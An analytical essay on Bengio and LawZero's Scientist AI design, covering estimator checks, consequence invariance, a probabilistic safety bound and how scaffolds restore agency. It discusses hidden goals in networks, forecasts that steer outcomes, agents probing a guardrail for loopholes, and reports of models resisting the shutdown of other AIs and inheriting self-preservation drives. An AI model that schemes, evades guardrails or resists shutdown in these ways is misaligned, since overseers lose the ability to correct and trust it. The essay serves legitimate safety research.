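Some kinds of argument are much more stable than others. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to ruin it every time. The protocol therefore suits accumulated evidence better than long deductions, and the researchers suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

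These results only partly apply to the Scientist AI. The estimator in the theorem is chosen to suit one particular prover, whereas the Scientist AI's estimator has frozen weights, so if developers later retrain the generator, it could find errors the estimator never learned to avoid. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure it describes, because each step requires the true answers. The guarantee also covers average results over many questions, so a prover could still win on a rare question about a catastrophe. A person judges the last claim in every debate, while the Scientist AI has no human judge within a query and is trained to approximate the posterior rather than to win a game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of the 2025 design, and they leave combining the two to future work.

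The theorem supports the general idea that an estimator can withstand a stronger arguer by reporting uncertainty, but it gives little reason to think that any particular trained network is neutral.

### When the estimator also supplies the likelihood

When the inference machine supplies the likelihood, as it often would in the 2025 design, the check compares a generator with an estimator that learned from the generator's theories. The evidence on subliminal learning supports starting the two from different weights, which removes one source of shared bias but not the bias the estimator picks up from those theories.

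The July 2026 design connects the generator and the estimator even more closely. The generator, called the Explainer, proposes statements during training, and the estimator learns about unobserved facts by assigning probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way of saving computation and "not an independent source of truth". If it never proposed rain, the estimator would get little training in estimating the probability of rain. An omission by the generator could therefore become a bias that both share, which would make both ways of passing the check possible at once.

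The design limits this by requiring the Explainer to ask whether a claim is true whenever a document in the training data makes that claim. A gardener's diary that mentions rain would therefore add rain to the list, even if the Explainer would otherwise have left it out. The requirement doesn't cover theories that nobody has written down, which are the ones a scientific tool would most need to judge fairly.

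Developers can restore some independence by computing part of the ratio without a network. If the prior depends on a theory's length in bits, ordinary code can calculate it. Simulators can supply likelihoods in much of physics and engineering, and small problems such as the lawn have exact posteriors. The scaffold could mix such problems into ordinary use and compare the network's answers with the computed ones. For the system as a whole, *AI Safety* (2026) similarly suggests supplementing the estimator's judgments with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls".

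These anchors are weakest where errors would do most to advance a hidden goal. A network could be accurate about molecules and gravitational waves, where anyone can check it, and still slant its estimates of what people will do with an answer. No simulator can supply likelihoods for those estimates, so the evidence has to come from records of what people actually did, which are sparse and often ambiguous.

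### Likelihood calls and discarded proposals

Every ratio needs a likelihood, which takes many calculations when a theory has to explain many results. Suppose the estimator scores 100 theories against 1,000 experimental results, one at a time, and reads 2,000 tokens each time. That takes 100,000 calls and 200 million tokens, which would cost $30 at the small-model price of $0.15 per million tokens used earlier. A leading model might cost far more, but still little compared with 1,000 experiments. However, 100,000 calls would be far too many for a guardrail that has to approve an action within a second.

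The auditor needs more data if the estimator is noisy. With exact likelihoods, one proposal of each hypothesis is enough to show that the ratios differ. If each estimated likelihood is off by a random 10%, the auditor would need about 1,800 ratios from each of two groups of hypotheses before a 1% difference between the groups reached three times the expected noise.

To produce exact samples rather than weighted ones, a system must also reject some proposals. It accepts each hypothesis with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio. The generator that puts rain at 0.30 would keep every proposal of rain and 51% of the others, discarding about a third overall. The generator that proposes rain once in 1,000 tries would need about 455 proposals for each one it kept. The system also needs the largest ratio in advance, which it cannot determine if the hypothesis with that ratio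 has never been proposed.

Losses multiply with each part of a long explanation, so an efficiency of 10%, which astronomers reached with a list of numbers, may not be achievable for pages of text. Developers could reserve the full correction for a random sample of queries and for high-stakes ones. The random sample would show how often the generator goes wrong in ordinary use. The high-stakes queries would take the most computation to check, because they tend to involve unusual situations, where the generator's proposals are likely to be poor and many more would be wasted.

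## Whether the constraints remove hidden agency or limit its expression

Comparing a generator with an estimator can show that the generator's proposals are biased, and importance weights can correct the answer, but neither step changes the generator. Most of the other constraints also leave the network unchanged. They restrict what it can remember, compute or send, and a hidden goal could remain inside it.

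Whether the constraints remove hidden agency or limit its expression matters when somebody relaxes them. Adding memory or tools to a network with no goal only makes it more useful, but if the constraints were holding back a goal, the addition gives that goal more influence.

### Four effects on a hidden goal

A constraint can stop a goal from forming in training, limit the search for ways to achieve it, limit its influence on the world, or make it easier to detect.

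| Constraint | When it applies | Stops a goal forming | Limits its search | Limits its influence | Makes it detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless operation | Deployment, and training if developers reset the network there too | A little, if applied in training | Across queries | If queries reveal little | Yes, auditors can repeat tests |
| Limited computation | Training and deployment | A little | Within a query | No | No |
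| Narrow outputs | Deployment | No | No | Yes | A little |
| Ensemble | Deployment, after separate training | No | No | With a median or abstention | If only some members have it |
| Generator–estimator check | Training and deployment | A little | No | Corrects the generator | If the estimator lacks the same bias |
| Consequence invariance | Training | Yes, by removing a reason for it | No | No | No |

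The third-column entries for statelessness and limited computation rest on theory, not on experiments with large networks. A stateless network can still follow a long-run strategy if each query describes the situation. Limited computation hinders elaborate plans more than compact habits, and an ensemble misses any goal that all its members share. Only consequence invariance is aimed mainly at preventing hidden goals from forming, and it does not restrain or expose a goal that forms anyway.

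### Why later restrictions leave a goal in place

A restriction added after training can change the query or what the scaffold does with the answer, but the weights stay the same.

Suppose a network has learned to lower its rain forecast from 0.4545 to 0.4445 whenever the homeowner owns no rain gauge. If the scaffold rounds forecasts to the nearest 5%, both become 45% and the difference disappears. But the rule is still in the weights, so if a user asks for whole percentages, the forecasts become 45% and 44%.

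A restriction that applies during training can affect which weights training selects, though not always for the better. If developers had computed the loss from the rounded forecasts, the honest and slanted networks would have had the same loss, and training could not have corrected the slant. Training on unrounded probabilities and rounding them only at release is therefore better. Removing a goal that has already formed takes more training, and developers first have to know what to train against.

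### Training that ignores consequences

Ordinary chatbots learn partly from people's approval, so training rewards them for the effects of their answers on people. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring consequence invariance. Under this requirement, the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network must not depend on the consequences of the network's answers, whether actual, predicted or desired.

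LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer who has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. One way to be right is to forecast a defeat and then play badly. Training that scored the player on future matches would reward this. The estimator's fixed training records are like matches that are already over, so it could not improve its score by influencing a future match.

The estimator still has to learn to forecast consequences, because the guardrail asks about them. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the loss into two parts:

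J = J(past) + J(future).

The first part trains the network to explain existing records. The second trains its forecasts to follow from those explanations, but holds the explanations fixed. If the records suggest that the sprinkler is broken, the second part can change the network's forecast for tomorrow's lawn, but it cannot change the network's belief about the sprinkler to make that forecast easier.

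The paper also gives a stricter definition based on symmetry. A training process is invariant if it treats a network exactly the same as its counterpart in which two futures, equally probable given everything so far, are swapped. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets its chance of moving right, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the network gives. A network could steer the point to +5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the point is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

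The line is symmetric about 0, so a symmetric network that forecasts 0.75 at +3 must forecast 0.25 at −3. A symmetric network therefore cannot steer towards +5, which requires 0.75 at both positions. It can still steer towards 0, because forecasting 0.25 at +3 and 0.75 at −3 satisfies the symmetry.

Real goals seldom have such opposites. A future in which people switch the system off differs in many ways from one in which they leave it running, so there may be no swap that preserves the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many usable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They also say the stricter requirement is hard to certify from a network's behaviour. The plain ban on consequence-dependent signals is easier to audit because an outsider can read the training code.

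### The 2026 safety bound

A dangerous network could still arise by accident, and the central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of that.

The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They compare the log-odds of H when the network answers behind its guardrail with the log-odds when the system refuses every query. They count the network as dangerous if answering raises the log-odds by more than a limit they have set. For example, if answering multiplies the odds of H by 100, the log-odds rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

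The theorem then sorts networks into bands of similar loss and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are still random.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times the share before it, which was at most R, so the average over the bands is at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were also a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

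The formal result needs only a finite C, and the assumption that training produces no kind of network that random initialization could not. Several further assumptions make the bound worth having:

1. R is small, because H requires many coordinated errors or very large ones.
2. C is small, because training contains no signal that favours dangerous networks.
3. The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to steer the system.
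4. The scaffold makes its own choices by explicit rules that people can audit.
5. Developers train the network from scratch on suitably labelled data.

The probabilities of H come from the exact posterior, not from the true state of the world, so a network that overlooks a hazard counts as safe if the data contain no evidence of it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This holds for the ideal posterior if its guarded deployment is safe, but for a real network it depends on R and C, neither of which can be computed directly in practice, according to Bengio and colleagues.

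### How rare dangerous networks are

Suppose a network is off by 0.01 on each of 20 queries about harm, and a disaster follows only if it underestimates the harm all 20 times. Each estimate can be too high or too low, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations with nearly the same loss, and only one of them is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues extend this idea to a chatbot for mental health, with the estimator checking every reply. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the estimator would have to approve 10,000 replies wrongly. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

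0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the related claim that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

In a neural network, the errors would not be independent, because every answer comes from the same weights. If one internal feature pushes all 20 estimates up or down together, half of the networks with that feature are dangerous. In the chatbot example, a rule such as "replies in a friendly tone are safe" could produce all 10,000 wrong approvals. If the rule took 100 bits to specify, a rough guess at its probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. That is tiny, but still nearly 20,000 orders of magnitude larger than the figure for independent errors.

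An appendix to the paper allows for shared errors by counting only the effective number of independent ones. It treats a network's errors as a direction in a space with many dimensions, some of which matter for H. If the direction is random and 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, those 10,000 contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they contain at least 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. If shared features reduced the million dimensions to 1,000 and the 10,000 to 10, the same formula would only limit that chance to 14%.

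The appendix then allows for an uneven starting distribution, the number of ways to cause H, and any accidental clues that help training find dangerous networks. In the million-dimensional case, training would cancel the whole advantage if it made each of the 10,000 errors only about 1.2 times as likely. If H required half of the squared error, instead of 2%, to fall on those queries, cancelling the advantage would require training to make each error about 10³⁵ times as likely.

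The paper acknowledges that its estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where a network can change a great deal with little effect on its accuracy. The rarity argument is therefore convincing against a scheme that needs thousands of separately tailored lies, but much less so against one simple bias that happens to have the same result.

### Whether rarity survives training

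Training routinely finds good forecasters, even though they are also extremely rare among random networks. The rarity of hidden agency among random networks therefore doesn't by itself prevent training from producing it, which is why the theorem compares networks with similar losses.

Bengio described the guarantee more simply in an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying it protects against anything that a randomly initialized network could do only with incredible luck. But a random network would also need such luck to forecast rain, so the useful comparison is with random networks that happen to be as accurate as the trained one. Those are too rare to sample by drawing networks at random.

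Training can favour a rule that usually works on the data, such as the word-matching shortcut that many of the 100 BERT copies learned. A bias towards underestimating harm would also have to fit the data, which could happen if people report only a small fraction of the harm that friendly chatbots do. A network could then learn that friendly replies are safe. An exact posterior might account for the missing reports, but a network that had not fully learned it might not.

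Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing directs training toward the dangerous networks within a band, because it never receives information about which ones they are. They accept that gradients and other quantities available to the training process could correlate with danger by accident. Their argument makes deliberate selection for harm unlikely, but the strength of accidental selection still has to be measured.

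### The argument from description length

Another argument for the absence of hidden agency, which Bengio and colleagues made in 2025, is that a hidden agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe cuts a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

Data can reverse this. A theory that posits an agenda becomes as probable as the plain theory if it predicts the data 1,024 times as well. That would be real evidence of a scheming agent somewhere, and an honest estimator should take it seriously. The 2026 paper points out that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without itself being malicious. If the evidence for such an agent were strong, the estimator would assign a higher probability to harm, and the scaffold would withhold more answers.

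The factor of 1,024 applies to each agenda separately. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, so if each combination described a different agenda, the agendas together could have as much prior weight as the plain theory. Most would push forecasts in different directions and largely cancel out, except where the same outcome, such as keeping the system running, would serve many different goals.

More importantly, the argument is about theories, not network weights. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 1.6 trillion bits whether or not a few of them encode an agenda. The usual training loss does not penalize ten more bits of hidden rule. Training does tend to favour simple solutions, so a weaker version of the argument may hold for weights, but there is no basis for applying the factor of 1,024 to them.

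### Goals that tests miss

A goal in the weights can also go unnoticed if it affects very few queries. If a rule applies to one query in a million, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, and its effect on the average loss is just as hard to detect. The 2026 design requires a minimum share of training queries to concern harm. This should help against a general tendency to underestimate harm, but less against a rule with an unusual trigger.

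The ELK in the title of Bengio's talk stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out internally. Bengio concedes that the estimator may leave out some of its knowledge but argues that it will not lie. The explanations in ordinary language help recover some of what is left out, but not knowledge that the network never puts into words.

An optimizer hidden in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would either reveal its agency in the explanations or need a coordinated pattern of errors, which their theorem treats as rare. The second part of this reply adds no independent evidence because it depends on the same rarity as the theorem, and that rarity has not been measured.

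### Goals that come with the data

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that language models inherit a drive for self-preservation by imitating human text. He thought imitation might also explain why models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, since it is hard to see how this would serve the models' own goals.

The Scientist AI's defence is contextualization, which labels text before the network trains on it. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are labelled as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a robot in a story says "I must not let them switch me off", the dataset records that the story's author wrote that line for a robot. The network learns to explain why the author wrote the line, whereas a conventional language model learns to produce it.

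The network must also judge whether each claim is true, so if a thousand people say that the Earth is flat, it might infer that they share a false belief. Learning to separate what people say from what is true should reduce direct imitation, including imitation of people's goals. But this cannot keep the network from learning about scheming, because explaining what a schemer wrote requires a model of the schemer's plans.

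The paper sets out requirements for contextualization but does not yet give a finished method. In the interview, host Rob Wiblin suggested an early version in which existing language models would label the sources and compile a set of trusted facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio said this was the plan. He also expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That seems reasonable for random errors, but a biased labelling model could make errors in one direction, for instance by recording reassuring claims about AI as facts. The paper's assumption of neutral data would then be false, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

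### Scaffolds that restore agency

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, objects that the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of success" and would end up with the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also argues that an AI probably could not predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design addresses the second point by training the estimator to forecast the effects of its own published answers. The first objection is harder to answer, because a successful predictor would attract users who want it to act.

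Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. For example, if a homeowner wants a green lawn at the end of August, a program can list three actions and query the predictor twice about each.

| Action | Chance of a green lawn | Chance of flooding the neighbour's cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Run the sprinkler all night | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Run it for an hour each morning | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Leave it off | 0.30 | 0.0005 |

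The program rejects every option with more than a 1% chance of flooding and picks the best one left, which is an hour each morning. The whole system now has a goal and acts on it, though the estimator has only answered six questions. Bengio and colleagues state that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not.

Wiblin put to Bengio the criticism that the predictor can serve as the basis of an agent, and Bengio agreed. He wants to build one because companies and their customers are demanding agents. In the short term, the predictor would check the actions of other companies' systems. Later, LawZero would use the same network to choose actions as well as judge their risks.

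Other requests would remove the remaining constraints one at a time.

| What users want | What the scaffold adds | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity between sessions | Notes copied into each query | Stateless operation |
| Answers to harder problems | Many calls, each reading the last one's output | The limit on computation per answer |
| Finished work | Tools, code and messages | Narrow outputs |
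| Lower cost | One network in place of five | The ensemble |
| Fewer refusals | A higher risk threshold | The guardrail |

The weights are the same in every row. If the network contains a dormant rule that favours some outcome, each addition gives the rule more information or more ways to affect the world. If the network has no goal, the system pursues only the goals in the scaffold's instructions, which can still be dangerous but which people can read.

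The safety of such an agent also depends on how hard it searches for actions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions. If the agent tries 1,000 harmful actions and the errors are independent, the guardrail has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of blocking them all. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could find such loopholes, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training.

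Bengio's remedy is to train one network jointly to choose actions and judge their harm. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the harm estimate is unreliable. This is better than letting a strong agent attack a fixed guardrail. However, the parts that propose and approve actions would share weights, so one error could affect both, as well as the uncertainty estimate meant to catch it. Bengio says the mathematics extends to agents, but the July 2026 theorem covers only the predictor.

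The 2026 paper sets conditions for giving the predictor tools. A tool call must reduce the error on the current query, and its result must go through contextualization before it enters the next input. Training must not reward the predictor for influencing the world through its calls. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that consequence invariance removes. Bengio instead proposes training on recorded experience from any agent, so that the network can learn the effects of actions without being rewarded for causing them.

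These conditions bind only developers who choose to follow them. Bengio said in the interview that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system, "fend for yourself". Technical safety would not prevent this, and he also called for international agreements.

### The experiments LawZero proposes

LawZero's plans include tests of honesty, tests of the labels and tests of the theorem's assumptions:

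- Train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, and compare each with an open model of the same size trained on the same data.
- Fine-tune a larger existing model with the Scientist AI's objective, and measure whether deception falls as the fine-tuning continues and whether the model keeps its abilities.
- Ask about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers stay consistent through paraphrase, translation and contradiction.
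- Search for dangerous networks within narrow bands of loss, since finding many would refute the claim that R is small.
- Test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training process predict which networks are dangerous, which would suggest that C is large.
- Study whether adding noise to training makes it less likely to concentrate on dangerous networks.

The fine-tuning experiment cannot confirm the theorem because, according to Bengio, the guarantee applies only to networks trained from scratch. The comparison of small models is a fairer test, but a model with fewer than 10 billion weights might be honest only because it lacks the ability to scheme. The search for dangerous networks can show that R is too large, but failing to find one would not prove that R is small enough.

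The only finding Bengio mentioned in April 2026 was that most open models' benchmark scores fell when his team fine-tuned them even slightly on anything. He concluded that these models had probably been overfitted to the tests. That makes it harder to tell whether the new objective reduces a model's abilities or only removes the inflation from its scores. He reported no measurements of honesty, and the July paper still lists the main empirical tests as future work.

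None of the listed experiments directly separates a network without a goal from one whose goal the constraints hold back. Researchers could train an estimator under all the constraints, then restore its memory, computation and tools one at a time in a simulated world. At each stage, they would repeat the original queries and check whether its forecasts had begun to favour some outcome. A consistent shift would be a sign of confined agency, but the scaffold's instructions could also cause one, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with several goals in the scaffold. If the forecasts did not shift, the network could still contain a rule with a rare trigger, but it would have passed a test that ordinary use under the constraints cannot provide.
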